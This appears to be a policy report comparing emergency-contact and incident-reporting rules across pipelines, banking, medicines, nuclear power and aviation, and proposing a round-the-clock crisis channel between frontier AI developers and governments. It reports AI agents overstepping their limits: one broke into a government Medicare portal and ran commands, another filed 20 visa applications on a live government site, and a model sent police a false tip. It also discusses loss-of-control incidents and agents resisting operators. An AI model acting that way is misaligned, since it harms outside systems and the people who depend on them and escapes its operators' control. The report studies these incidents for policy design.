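The 2021 directive gave operators 12 hours after identifying a cybersecurity incident to report it to CISA. TSA extended this to 24 hours in May 2022. The Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2023) explains that TSA made the change after discussions with industry, and that the new deadline matched the one for railways and aviation. The extension probably did little harm, since operators must still report as soon as practicable and can do so by telephone. But the 12-hour deadline was not unreasonable, given that nuclear plants have to call within one hour.

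TSA's definition of an incident does more to prevent delay than its reporting deadline. An event counts even while the operator is still investigating whether it is malicious, suspicious or harmless, so the operator cannot wait for an answer before reporting it. A similar definition for AI incidents would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare break-in by mid-August.

The first report can be incomplete, but the operator must add missing information within 24 hours of obtaining it. The report should identify the affected pipelines and give a telephone number or email address for the person making it. It should also state who has already been told, the actual or possible impact, and any response the operator is planning or considering. State AI laws require much less of this information. CISA and TSA share the reports with each other, so an operator does not have to file twice.

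### Industry objections

Before issuing its directives, TSA sent drafts to pipeline trade associations, held conference calls and adopted some of the associations' suggestions, according to slides in the records of PHMSA (2021). The railways, which received similar directives, were less satisfied. In November 2021 Thomas Farmer of the Association of American Railroads told a House committee that TSA had not answered a proposal the industry submitted that summer, as Progressive Railroading's *TSA’s new rail-cybersecurity directives are unnecessary, AAR’s Farmer tells Congress* reports.

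Companies now complain mostly about duplication. The Coast Guard requires ports and ships to report cyber incidents "without delay" to the National Response Center, a federal desk for emergency reports. CISA is writing a broader rule that would allow 72 hours to report substantial incidents and 24 hours to report ransom payments. A pipeline facility at a port might have to follow both rules and TSA's, each with its own definition of an incident. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* says a panel convened by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, heard this complaint again in 2026.

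The Congressional Research Service notes that nobody knows how many facilities the overlap would affect. Still, filling in three forms during an attack is a poor use of an engineer's time, and a single shared form would be better. The objection applies less to naming a coordinator, because an operator does that once and then keeps the details up to date.

### A permanent rule still to come

TSA issued the directive under emergency powers. Such orders lapse after 90 days unless an oversight board of cabinet secretaries and other senior officials, or their designees, ratifies them. TSA has since renewed this one a year at a time. The 2024 version ran until 29 May 2025, but the duty seems to have continued. PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Security Paperwork Gets Another Routine TSA Extension* (2025) describes TSA's request in June 2025 to keep collecting coordinators' contact details. A paperwork statement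 by TSA (2026) still listed a pipeline directive as mandatory in January 2026.

In November 2024 TSA proposed a permanent rule, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, which it had not finalised by June 2026. The Congressional Research Service says the rule would cover 115 pipeline facilities and systems, along with railways and bus companies. It warns that President Trump's order to reduce regulatory burdens could delay the rule or change its scope.

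The proposal would keep the coordinator and the 24-hour deadline, and would also require operators to designate an accountable executive in their plans. Pipeline operators would then have both an accountable officer and a 24-hour contact.

CISA's broader rule would cover about 316,000 organisations but would not require any of them to name an officer. Congress set a deadline of October 2025 for the rule. In July, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported that the agency expected to finish it by September, but companies were still waiting on 28 September, according to Poireault's *US* (2026).

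No public audit appears to have measured how quickly pipeline coordinators answer or whether they know what to do next. GAO has described TSA's directives and identified wider problems with transport cybersecurity. TSA could test this by calling the coordinators of all 115 pipeline facilities and systems in one night.

### The first hour

| | Shared hazardous-cargo line | Pipeline coordinator |
|---|---|---|
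| Who is likely to call | Firefighters and transport workers | TSA and CISA |
| When someone must be reachable | While the cargo is in transit | Always |
| What the person must know | How to handle the material, or how to reach an expert immediately | No technical knowledge required |
| Power over the company | None | None required |
| Known tests of the number | Inspectors dial it | None published |

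When a truck overturns at 2 a.m. and a drum starts to leak, the fire crew finds the emergency number and the shipper's contract number on the shipping papers. A specialist at the call centre looks up the product and tells the crew what it reacts with and how far back people should stand. The specialist cannot give the shipper orders, but this hardly matters in the first hour because the fire crew controls the scene.

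A warning about a pipeline is different, because the caller cannot act on it. If CISA learns at 2 a.m. that hackers are inside an operator's network, only the operator can disconnect the affected computers or stop the pumps. A coordinator at the company who does not understand the technical details can still be useful, because she knows who is on shift and they will take her call seriously. An outside call centre could give better general advice on hacking but might lose time looking for the right person at the company. A shared contact service for AI developers would have the same difficulty.

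The weakness of relying on a coordinator is that it adds a step between receiving a warning and acting on it. At Colonial, a supervisor who was already at work ordered the shutdown. An operator could remove that step by registering its night supervisors as alternates and routing the coordinator's calls to the control room after hours.

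## Banking: evidence on personal accountability

Since March 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required British banks to tell their regulators in writing which executive is accountable for each important part of the business. It does not require banks to give officials a round-the-clock contact. But researchers know more about its effects than about those of the named posts in medicines and aviation, because one of the regulators has surveyed firms about what changed.

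### Why Britain started naming bankers

HBOS, one of Britain's largest banks, nearly collapsed in 2008, yet the regulator fined only one of its executives, Peter Cummings, who ran corporate lending. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or pointing to committees. It wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The regime that followed has four main parts:

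- **Approval.** Before taking a senior post, a candidate needs the approval of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and markets, or both.
- **Statement of responsibilities.** This document lists what each senior manager answers for. Some duties come with the post, so the head of operations answers for technology. The firm has to divide others, such as outsourcing, among its senior managers.
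- **Responsibilities map.** The firm sets out in one place how its management fits together, which makes it easier to spot a task that nobody owns.
- **Duty of responsibility.** When a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the senior manager in charge of that area. It must show that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that post could reasonably have taken to prevent or stop the breach.

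Parliament originally put the burden on managers to prove they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped this requirement before it took effect. This made cases harder to bring, but it was fair, because executives who have to prove their innocence will spend a lot of time collecting documents for their defence.

The regime also limits how long a bank can leave a role without an approved holder. Someone without approval may cover an unexpected absence for up to 12 weeks, and since April 2026 the bank has only had to apply for approval within that time, not obtain it.

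### What firms told the regulator

The PRA sent a voluntary survey to 140 banks and insurers for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), and 120 replied. One part of the survey went to the senior manager responsible for the regime at each firm, and the other went to the people who administered it. The PRA also surveyed its own supervisors, interviewed practitioners and reviewed regulatory data.

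Of the senior managers who answered, 94% said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 96% of the administrators. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

These figures come mostly from firms reporting on themselves to their own supervisor. The senior managers who answered were also responsible for making the regime work at their firms, so few were likely to call it a failure. The PRA itself advised some caution. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample was less than 10% of the firms the PRA regulates. The sample's size matters less than the self-reporting, because 120 candid answers from a balanced sample would be informative.

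The answers about specific practices are easier to believe. When the PRA asked which areas of the firm the regime had affected, 94% of firms reported better handovers between managers and 79% reported clearer board responsibilities. One would expect both changes when people have to write down who does what.

Other evidence in the evaluation is less flattering to the regime, or harder to interpret:

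- The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank employees each year whether senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. Agreement rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence than the PRA's survey because employees were judging their bosses, but the group of employees surveyed changed over time and there was no comparison with banks outside the regime.
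- Firms reported nearly 400 events between 2014 and 2018 that led them to cut a responsible person's bonus. The data did not show that the regime had added to these cuts.
- Firms must tell the PRA when they discipline someone for breaking its conduct rules. In about four and a half years they sent 16 notices about senior managers, out of roughly 7,850 senior posts.

The PRA called the number of notices modest. This may be because senior managers behave well, or because firms prefer to settle problems quietly. Some firms were nervous about hiring anyone with a bad mark on their reference. That gives managers a strong reason to resist a formal warning and employers a reason to avoid giving one.

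### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the government and both regulators began a review that aims to halve the regime's burden on firms. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) concluded from a decade of experience that several of the legal requirements did not improve governance or conduct. Most of the 58 respondents supported the changes.

The first changes took effect in April 2026. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, firms may now take up to six months to tell regulators about changes to their statements and maps. That delay is tolerable for documents that supervisors consult in meetings, but an emergency contact list six months out of date would be useless.

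The regulators proposed larger changes in October. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that firms would no longer have to formally certify every year that staff below the senior managers are fit for their jobs. Firms could also fill some senior posts by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval. The FCA expects firms to save £229.9 million a year, but says it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent problems. Lawyers have warned that unsuitable people could be appointed, according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. The changes depend on a bill that was still before Parliament in October.

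The reforms keep the named senior managers and their duty to take reasonable steps. This is modest evidence in favour of both, since the government was looking for requirements to remove and most firms wanted less paperwork. It suggests that naming a few people at the top is worth the effort, though certifying the thousands of staff below them may not be.

### TSB's failed migration

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but many customers could not use online, mobile or telephone banking. The failure affected all 550 branches, and some problems lasted for months. SABIS, the IT arm of TSB's Spanish owner, had built the platform and ran it with the help of its own suppliers.

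The two regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million in December 2022. Four months later the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, who had been the bank's chief information officer. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) set the penalty at £116,600 and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled. The PRA relied on a conduct rule that requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business within the rules. It had to establish three things:

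| What the PRA had to show | What it relied on |
|---|---|
| Abarca was responsible for the area | His statement of responsibilities covered IT, and he was in charge of the relationship with SABIS |
| TSB broke a requirement in that area | The bank did not supervise SABIS adequately, as the outsourcing rules require |
| He did not take reasonable steps to prevent this | He relied on SABIS's assurances without enough checking, and did not have its abilities formally reassessed after early services ran into trouble |

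The first row was easy to prove because TSB had written down Abarca's responsibilities in advance. Without that statement, he could have argued that a committee ran the migration or that another executive handled outsourcing. He did share the outsourcing duty with another senior manager, but the bank had recorded which of them was responsible for SABIS.

Most of the argument was about the third row. About two weeks before the move, SABIS sent TSB a letter saying it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the confirmations from SABIS's suppliers contained caveats. Abarca told his colleagues in a single paragraph that SABIS was ready and that they could rely on the letter. He did not attach it, and the board's papers did not include it. He also did not check whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' claims. Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish company before he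 joined TSB, which may have made him more willing to trust SABIS.

The PRA found that Abarca's failings contributed to the disruption, but it did not have to prove that better checks would have prevented it. The direct causes were mostly errors in configuration, capacity and code, and the PRA did not accuse him of making them. A regulator enforcing a duty to take reasonable steps therefore does not have to prove causation, which the Cypriot prosecutors failed to do in the Helios case. Causation would be even harder to prove with an AI model whose behaviour its developers cannot fully explain.

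The PRA penalised Abarca even though it accepted that he had been instrumental in postponing the move from November 2017 and that he believed TSB would not go ahead until it was ready. An executive at a frontier developer could make a similar mistake by relying only on a contractor's letter when telling the board that a test environment has no route to the internet.

The fine came five years after the migration, too late to help customers who had been locked out of their accounts. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what was reasonable. The case gives other chief information officers some useful guidance, but it is only one example.

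### Few penalties

HSF Kramer wrote in 2026, ten years after the regime began, that there had been no cases under the duty of responsibility. The two regulators have penalised a few senior managers under the conduct rules, as in the TSB case, but neither appears to publish a running total.

Investigations are more common than penalties. By September 2020 the FCA had opened 34 investigations, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reports that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022. The law firm Ashurst found that the FCA began investigating 45 individuals between November 2024 and July 2025, including seven senior managers.

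The small number of penalties could mean that the threat works or that managers no longer take it seriously, and the totals are consistent with both. Being investigated is unpleasant and can damage a career even without a fine, so the threat is probably larger than the number of fines suggests.

Stronger evidence that liability changes bankers' behaviour comes from nineteenth-century New England. In a 2021 paper, Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied state laws that began to protect a wife's property from her husband's creditors. The laws covered only couples who married after they took effect, so otherwise similar bankers had different amounts of family wealth at stake. Banks whose managers married later, and so had less to lose, borrowed more heavily, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. This is good evidence that personal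 liability makes managers more careful about risk, but it doesn't show whether they would report a problem sooner.

### Do people refuse the post?

In the PRA's survey, 83% of firms said the regime had not made any senior post hard to fill. A few had trouble finding heads of operations, whose duties are broad, and chief risk officers. Some struggled to recruit from technology companies, partly because demand for those skills was high and partly because people outside finance did not know the regime. AI developers compete for many of the same people, so they might have more trouble than banks.

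Security officers are more worried. In a 2024 survey by BlackFog, 70% of IT security decision-makers said that stories of security chiefs facing personal liability had lowered their opinion of the job. BlackFog sells security products and the question was about opinions, so the result does not show that people are turning the job down. Still, companies would be wise to offer the officer insurance, legal help and a budget.

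Personal liability can also make managers too cautious. Half the firms in the PRA's survey said the regime had made the industry more risk-averse. In a bank this might mean slower decisions and longer memos. During an AI incident, caution could lead an officer to halt a model early, which would usually be good, but it could also lead the officer to wait for a lawyer before calling the government.

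### Uber's hidden breach

In November 2016 hackers told Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, that they had stolen data from the company. The data included information on about 57 million passengers and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to the FTC ten days before.

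Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for reporting flaws. The hackers signed agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. Nobody told the FTC, and Sullivan gave Uber's next chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a misleading account of the breach. Uber's new management discovered the truth and made the breach public in November 2017.

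A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

Sullivan's conviction alarmed many security officers, although prosecutors did not charge him with letting the hackers in. If he had reported the breach promptly, he almost certainly would not have been prosecuted. The complaint that he became a scapegoat is better founded, because trial evidence showed that Travis Kalanick, the chief executive in 2016, knew about the breach and the payment, and prosecutors did not charge him. A written record of who had to decide on disclosure would have made it harder to blame Sullivan alone.

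### The case against SolarWinds' security chief

SolarWinds is a US company that sells network management software. Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to the software, and about 18,000 customers had downloaded the update by the time the attack came to light in December 2020. In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about how good the company's security was.

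A federal judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He said the claims about how SolarWinds had disclosed the attack relied on hindsight and speculation, but he let the SEC proceed with a fraud claim over a statement on the company's website about its security practices. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, and neither the company nor Brown paid a penalty.

This case gives security officers more reason for concern than Uber's. The SEC built its complaint partly on presentations and messages in which Brown and his colleagues had described the company's weaknesses. Writing such warnings is a large part of a security officer's job. If the warnings can later be used as evidence of fraud against the person who wrote them, some officers will raise problems in conversation instead of in writing. The SEC would answer that the problem was the gap between the warnings and the public statement,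 and that companies should correct the statement. That is right in principle, but a security chief often does not control what the company publishes.

Brown spent two years defending a case that ended with no finding against him. His experience may discourage people from taking such jobs even though he paid no fine.

### Does liability lead people to hide incidents?

Some people hide incidents, though not always to protect themselves. In a 2023 survey by the security company Bitdefender, 42% of IT and security professionals said they had been told to keep quiet about a breach that they knew they should report, and about 30% said they had kept quiet. These figures are rough, since they come from a vendor's poll of around 400 people, but they suggest that much of the pressure comes from employers. Personal liability for silence could help an officer resist that pressure, because the risk of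 prison is a strong argument to put to a chief executive.

No study appears to have tested whether personal liability for security officers changes how quickly companies report incidents. The closest evidence is that Danish air traffic controllers filed more reports under a law that protected those who reported incidents and punished those who didn't.

The evidence is easier to interpret when sorted by what officers are liable for. Liability for the incident itself gives an officer a reason to hide it, because reporting it starts the case against them. The TSB fine was for poor precautions. This kind of liability discourages reporting less, because the precautions came before the incident and an inquiry will probably examine them anyway, and because an officer who took care can report without much fear. Liability for hiding an incident encourages early reporting, because officers are punished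 only for failing to report. Germany takes this approach when it fines a drug company's safety officer for failing to notify the authorities.

British regulators have used this kind of liability too. In 2024 the FCA fined Kristo Käärmann, chief executive of the payments company Wise, £350,000 for not disclosing a penalty from the tax authority for failing to pay tax on time. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, over a letter in which the bank misled the FCA about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. Both cases were simpler to judge than TSB's because the regulator did not have to decide what a careful engineer would have done.

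Regulators cannot keep the two kinds of liability entirely separate, because an officer who failed to take precautions has more to hide, and the first call to report an incident may give investigators the evidence they need. Regulators can reduce the incentive to hide such failures by giving credit for prompt reports and by penalising concealment more heavily than the poor precautions it was meant to hide.

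## Which rules would work between AI developers and governments

No industry's rules would suit frontier AI without changes, but nearly every part of a crisis channel already exists in some industry. The table sorts the requirements by the five functions.

| | Accountable officer | Duty officer | 24-hour contact point | Alternate | Receiving desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines (EU) | QPPV | None required | QPPV, under guidance | A stand-in on the same number | A database for routine reports |
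| Nuclear power (US) | A corporate officer for nuclear safety | Shift manager, with full emergency powers | Direct lines to the control room | A senior manager, after a formal handover | NRC operations centre, always staffed |
| Aviation | Accountable manager or executive | Flight dispatcher (US) | Security coordinator (US) | Alternate coordinator at US airlines | Accident investigators' response centre (US) |
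| Hazardous cargo (US) | None | None | Someone who knows the cargo or can reach an expert at once | None required | None; fire crews make the calls |
| Pipelines (US) | Proposed | None required | Cybersecurity coordinator or alternate | At least one | CISA |
| Banking (UK) | Senior managers | None | None | Temporary cover for up to 12 weeks | Not part of the regime |
| Frontier AI (New York and Illinois, from 2027) | None | None | None | Second and third contacts | State offices, with no duty to staff them at night |

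Only the nuclear rules cover all five functions in one system. The two AI laws are strongest on alternates. They require two substitutes for the contact, but the contact has no duty to answer at night.

### Medicines: one number for thirty countries

The single telephone number is the part of the medicines rules most worth copying. Frontier developers have users in most countries but offices in only a few, and their agents can cause trouble anywhere with an internet connection. An official in Wellington who finds an agent in a hospital's network should be able to call the developer without knowing which department in San Francisco runs it. As with a QPPV, the officer's stand-in should answer the same number, and someone who can search the records should be available at night.

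The low threshold for a valid report would also work for AI incidents. Drug companies must report a suspected reaction once they have four basic facts. For an AI incident, these could be whose agent was involved, which outside system it touched, what it did there and who noticed. Nobody would have to show that the agent had caused harm or explain why it acted.

The deadlines would not work for AI incidents, because an agent can enter a server, copy its files and leave before anyone wakes up. The residence rule would not work either. The EU can require a QPPV to live there because few drug companies would give up its market. A country of five million people cannot expect every AI developer to post an officer there, so the contact number has to work across borders.

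A bigger problem is that a QPPV's duties come with a licence to sell a medicine. OpenAI did not sell the model that entered the Medicare portal, so a duty tied to sales would not have applied. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a similar case at Anthropic, which was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August, none of which the department processed.

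Ortega (2025) makes one of the more detailed proposals for AI in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Developers and a government agency would each name contact points, with telephone lines or inboxes that someone watches at all hours, and notices would be due within 24 hours. But the plan covers only systems that a developer has released to the public, which looks like a mistake after the incidents of 2026.

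Drug regulators can suspend a medicine in their own country, but a similar power would also be much weaker against AI. A ban on OpenAI's products in Australia would not have kept the agent out of the portal, because OpenAI was running the agent internally.

### Nuclear power: someone who can act at night

The nuclear rules are the best template for the first hours of an incident, because the shift manager can act without permission and staff call when in doubt. The duty to report anything nobody understands would also transfer, and it would apply often because AI engineers cannot fully explain how their models behave.

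Some AI incidents could move too fast for a shift manager to handle. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, such as groups of agents interacting faster than people can follow. These would be similar to a reactor's emergency shutdown or a stock exchange's trading halt. Gruetzemacher prefers planned escalation, with people authorising each step, when an AI deliberately resists its operators. A duty officer may not know in the first minutes which kind of incident is happening, but it makes sense to cut a job's network access automatically in both cases because this is easy to reverse.

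#### Agreed classes

Emergency classes are harder to copy, because AI developers do not yet have anything comparable to a reactor's instrument readings. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which describes ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. It recommends that developers set criteria and severity scores, but lists severity scores among the areas that need future work.

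The document usefully defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. Such an incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company, unlike most of the incidents in the state AI laws.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, the first serious test of escalation rules for AI, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied eight criteria to ten incidents. Most of the team had developed the criteria at Arcadia Impact, a research organisation. Under the criteria, five incidents needed international coordination, two deserved an alert and three needed no international response. The only loss-of-control case was one of the two that deserved an alert. That may be right, but ten cases are too few to show where the boundaries between the groups should lie.

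One proposed criterion could go into law now. It would require immediate escalation, even before any harm occurs, if a model has helped someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if its weights have leaked, or if the developer has lost control of it. This is based on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox. A developer may know that its weights were stolen but never learn what the thief does with them, so a rule triggered only by injury may never require a report.

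#### The regulator and the licence

The NRC's operations officers can question a control room about a failing pump, but government AI experts often work in a different office from the one that receives incident reports. New York placed its AI office in a department that supervises banks and insurers. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that the institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Governments can fix this by keeping one trained person on shift at the desk that receives reports, with the phone numbers of experts who have agreed to take night calls.

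The NRC also licenses each plant and each senior operator, but no government licenses frontier developers in this way. Licensing matters less for a telephone line than for other safety rules, because answering a call is easy. US inspectors enforce the rule on emergency numbers for hazardous cargo with fines of a few thousand dollars. A licence would matter more if a developer refused to halt a dangerous model. The British committee lists the lack of a power to halt deployment among ten gaps in the country's framework.

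The counties around a nuclear plant know that an accident there could affect them because the plant stays in one place, but a frontier AI developer can't list in advance the places an incident could affect.

### Aviation: an officer with a budget

Aviation has the best precedent for the accountable officer, because European airlines must give their accountable manager the authority to pay for whatever the safety rules require. At a frontier developer, those requirements would include monitoring, log storage and a night shift. The regulator's veto over a new accountable manager would also be worth copying, as would the rule that the person who checks compliance does not run a department being checked.

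Airlines need a certificate to fly, which gives the regulator leverage over the accountable manager. That leverage had little effect at Helios Airways because Cyprus lacked the expertise to judge the warnings. Most governments would also lack the expertise to judge a frontier developer's claim that a test environment was secure.

Aviation handles harm abroad much better than AI does. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes investigates, so it was clear that Greece should investigate when a Cypriot airliner hit a hillside near Athens. AI has no such agreement. The British committee notes that companies based in the United States and China develop most frontier models, which puts them beyond the reach of British law.

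AI rules should therefore borrow the accountable officer mainly from aviation, the duty officer and receiving desk from nuclear power, and the single international number from medicines regulation.

### The Medicare case under other industries' clocks

OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The table treats 12 August as the moment of discovery and counts each industry's deadline from then.

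| Rule | Notice due | Days before OpenAI's email |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: an emergency discovered after it ended | 12 August, within an hour | 29 |
| Aviation: an accident or serious incident | 12 August, without delay | 29 |
| Pipelines: a cybersecurity incident | 13 August | 28 |
| Aviation: a lesser event already known to the employer | 15 August | 26 |
| Medicines: an emerging safety issue | 17 August | 24 |
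| Medicines: a serious suspected reaction | 27 August | 14 |

Even the slowest of these rules would have brought the notice forward by two weeks. Starting the deadline at discovery, rather than at the end of the investigation, matters much more than whether it is an hour or three days.

Detection took 54 of the 95 days between the break-in and the agency's first contact with OpenAI, so a perfect contact rule could have shortened the delay by at most 41 days, or 43%.

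The same pattern appeared in a second Anthropic case, in which one of the company's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. According to Hoefer, Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic noticed, so even an immediate call would have been about two months late. Governments that want to hear sooner need to require developers to monitor for incidents as well as provide contacts.

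Some evidence also suggests that developers use a known channel when one exists. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the think tank GovAI. Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office is the obvious recipient for such a notice, but Australia had no equivalent.

### A design with numbers

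Suppose a frontier developer has one accountable officer, a duty officer on shift at all hours, and two alternates at home who can take over from the duty officer. The government has a receiving desk with one person always on shift.

The accountable officer funds the rota, approves the procedures and answers for both afterwards, but nobody has to contact this person before acting. The duty officer, acting alone, can stop any training run or internal agent. The halt stands until a named senior manager formally takes over the decision.

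Products that the public uses need a different rule, because a hospital may depend on the model that the duty officer wants to stop. The duty officer could suspend the product's ability to act on outside systems for an hour, after which a senior manager would have to extend or lift the restriction.

#### Staffing one post

Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If holidays, illness and training leave each person 44 working weeks a year, the number rises to 4.2 × 52 ÷ 44, or just under five.

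The developer therefore needs five duty officers, and the government needs five people for its desk. If each duty officer costs $250,000 a year, the developer pays $1.25 million a year. OpenAI's search for other victims of its agents cost more than that every three days. A company that already has engineers on shift would pay less, because it would mainly need to train them and authorize them to halt a model.

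#### The chance of reaching someone

Suppose each of the three people has a 0.8 probability of answering within 15 minutes. If their absences are independent, the chance that none of them answers in time is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or about one call in 125.

The 99.2% chance of an answer within 15 minutes depends on all three telephones ringing at once. If the caller instead waits 15 minutes for each person in turn, the chance is 80% after 15 minutes, 96% after half an hour and 99.2% after 45 minutes. Calling all three at once costs nothing extra and saves up to half an hour.

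The independence assumption is too generous. All three people may be at the same company retreat, away on New Year's Eve, or relying on the same mobile network or paging software. The incident itself could also make them unreachable if an AI agent inside the company's systems disrupts the telephones.

Suppose a shared cause like these makes everyone unreachable 5% of the time, while each person still answers 80% of calls overall. The rest of the time, each person's chance of answering is 0.8 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84. The chance of reaching at least one of three people is then 0.95 × (1 − 0.158³), or about 0.946. About one attempt in 19 reaches nobody, compared with one in 125 if the three were unavailable independently.

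A fourth person would raise the figure only from 94.6% to 94.9%, and adding more people could not raise it above 95%. The company would do better to remove the shared cause. It could put one alternate in another city with a different telephone provider, and give the duty officer a landline that does not depend on the company's network.

#### Three classes and their deadlines

The duty officer needs a short chart. The one below uses facts a developer can observe for itself and includes the immediate triggers from Gomez and colleagues.

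| Class | What the duty officer sees | Call the government |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent got past a control but stayed inside the company's systems | By the end of the next working day |
| 2 | An agent acted on an outside system without permission and has stopped | Within four hours |
| 3 | An agent is still active outside, the company cannot stop a model, weights have leaked, or a model has helped someone with a weapon of mass destruction | Immediately, and within one hour |

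As at a nuclear plant, the duty officer would have 15 minutes to classify the incident once the facts were available, and the deadline would run from that classification. If no one had classified it after 15 minutes, the deadline would start anyway.

The Medicare break-in and the visa applications would have been class 2. An agent still inside a hospital's network would be class 3, even if no patient had been harmed. The boundaries will need correcting after a few dozen real cases. The NRC already understood reactors, and it still took 20 months after Three Mile Island to settle its four classes.

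The developer should call both the desk in its own country and the national contact point in the country where the agent acted, and give them the same message. Otherwise the home government decides what to tell its neighbours, as happened with the cryptography findings.

#### The first message

Ortega suggests a form with fields for what led to the incident, its effects and what the company has done about it. A crisis form should also include a field for what the company does not know. In August, OpenAI could have completed such a form within minutes.

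| The form asks | A possible answer on 12 August |
|---|---|
| Which class is it? | 2 |
| What happened, and when? | An internal agent ran commands on a Services Australia statistics portal on 19 June |
| Is it still going on? | The agent has stopped, but the way in may still be open |
| Who else is affected? | Possibly three other Australian systems |
| What has the company done? | It is searching its records of earlier runs |
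| What does it not know or understand? | Whether the agent took passwords |
| Whom has it told? | Nobody else yet |
| Which number reaches the duty officer, and when is the next call? | A direct line; six hours from now |

The caller reads the answers aloud, then sends them in writing. The desk repeats the main points, gives the caller a reference number and records the time. The form has no box for the legal definition of an incident because a lawyer can deal with that later.

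#### Checking who is calling

A crisis line attracts impostors. Someone posing as an official could try to have a competitor's model switched off, and someone posing as a developer could start a panic. The caller might also be an AI model. An AI model gave the Philadelphia police a false tip, and an AI model sent the State Department 20 visa applications.

The simplest defence against impersonation is to ring back on a number that the other side registered in advance, which takes about a minute. Both sides also need a second method for when the telephone network is down, such as code words that they change every month. The contact desk should take reports from anyone, because a stranger may have found a real problem, but it should not release technical details or issue instructions until it has checked who is calling.

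The duty officer can also check a warning about an agent against the company's own logs, which should show traces of the problem if the warning is genuine. If the caller is persuasive but the logs are unclear, wrongly halting the job for an hour usually does less harm than wrongly letting it run.

#### When the government calls first

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers create channels for reports from affected outsiders. When a government uses such a channel, the developer's duty officer should have to answer within 15 minutes and say within an hour whether any of the company's AI agents contacted the system in question.

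An hour should be enough if officials can supply a network address and an approximate time. OpenAI's large search was slow and expensive because it covered billions of old runs, whereas an official who has just found an intruder needs only one night's records.

Officials responding to an incident may not know which developer's AI agent is involved. GovAI recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer, but until they exist, officials may have to call every frontier developer at once. If there are ten, nine will search their logs and find nothing, wasting perhaps nine hours of engineers' time. That is acceptable when an agent has broken into a hospital's systems, but excessive for a parking website.

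These calls are also the only part of the design that could reduce the time it takes to detect an incident. They would not have helped in the Medicare case, because the agency had not noticed anything either.

#### Unannounced tests

Officials should call each developer once a month without warning, mostly at night and sometimes on public holidays, when several contacts are most likely to be unavailable for the same reason. They should time how long it takes to reach someone with the power to halt a model, then ask a question that can be answered only with access to the developer's systems, such as how many agents are currently connected to the internet. Developers should test the government's contact desk in the same way.

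FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), a commentary on US federal cybersecurity, argues that a completed assessment cannot show whether defences and response procedures will work together during an actual attack.

Twelve successful calls in a year would be weak evidence that a line is reliable, because a line that failed 22% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all twelve. To show with the same confidence that a line works 99.2% of the time, officials would need about 373 successful calls in a row. Monthly tests are good at finding wrong numbers and officers without access, but they cannot show that a line is nearly perfect, so the two sides also need occasional full exercises that last for hours and include a real halt.

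### How current proposals compare

Many people now agree that governments should hear about AI incidents. Fewer have worked out who should answer the telephone.

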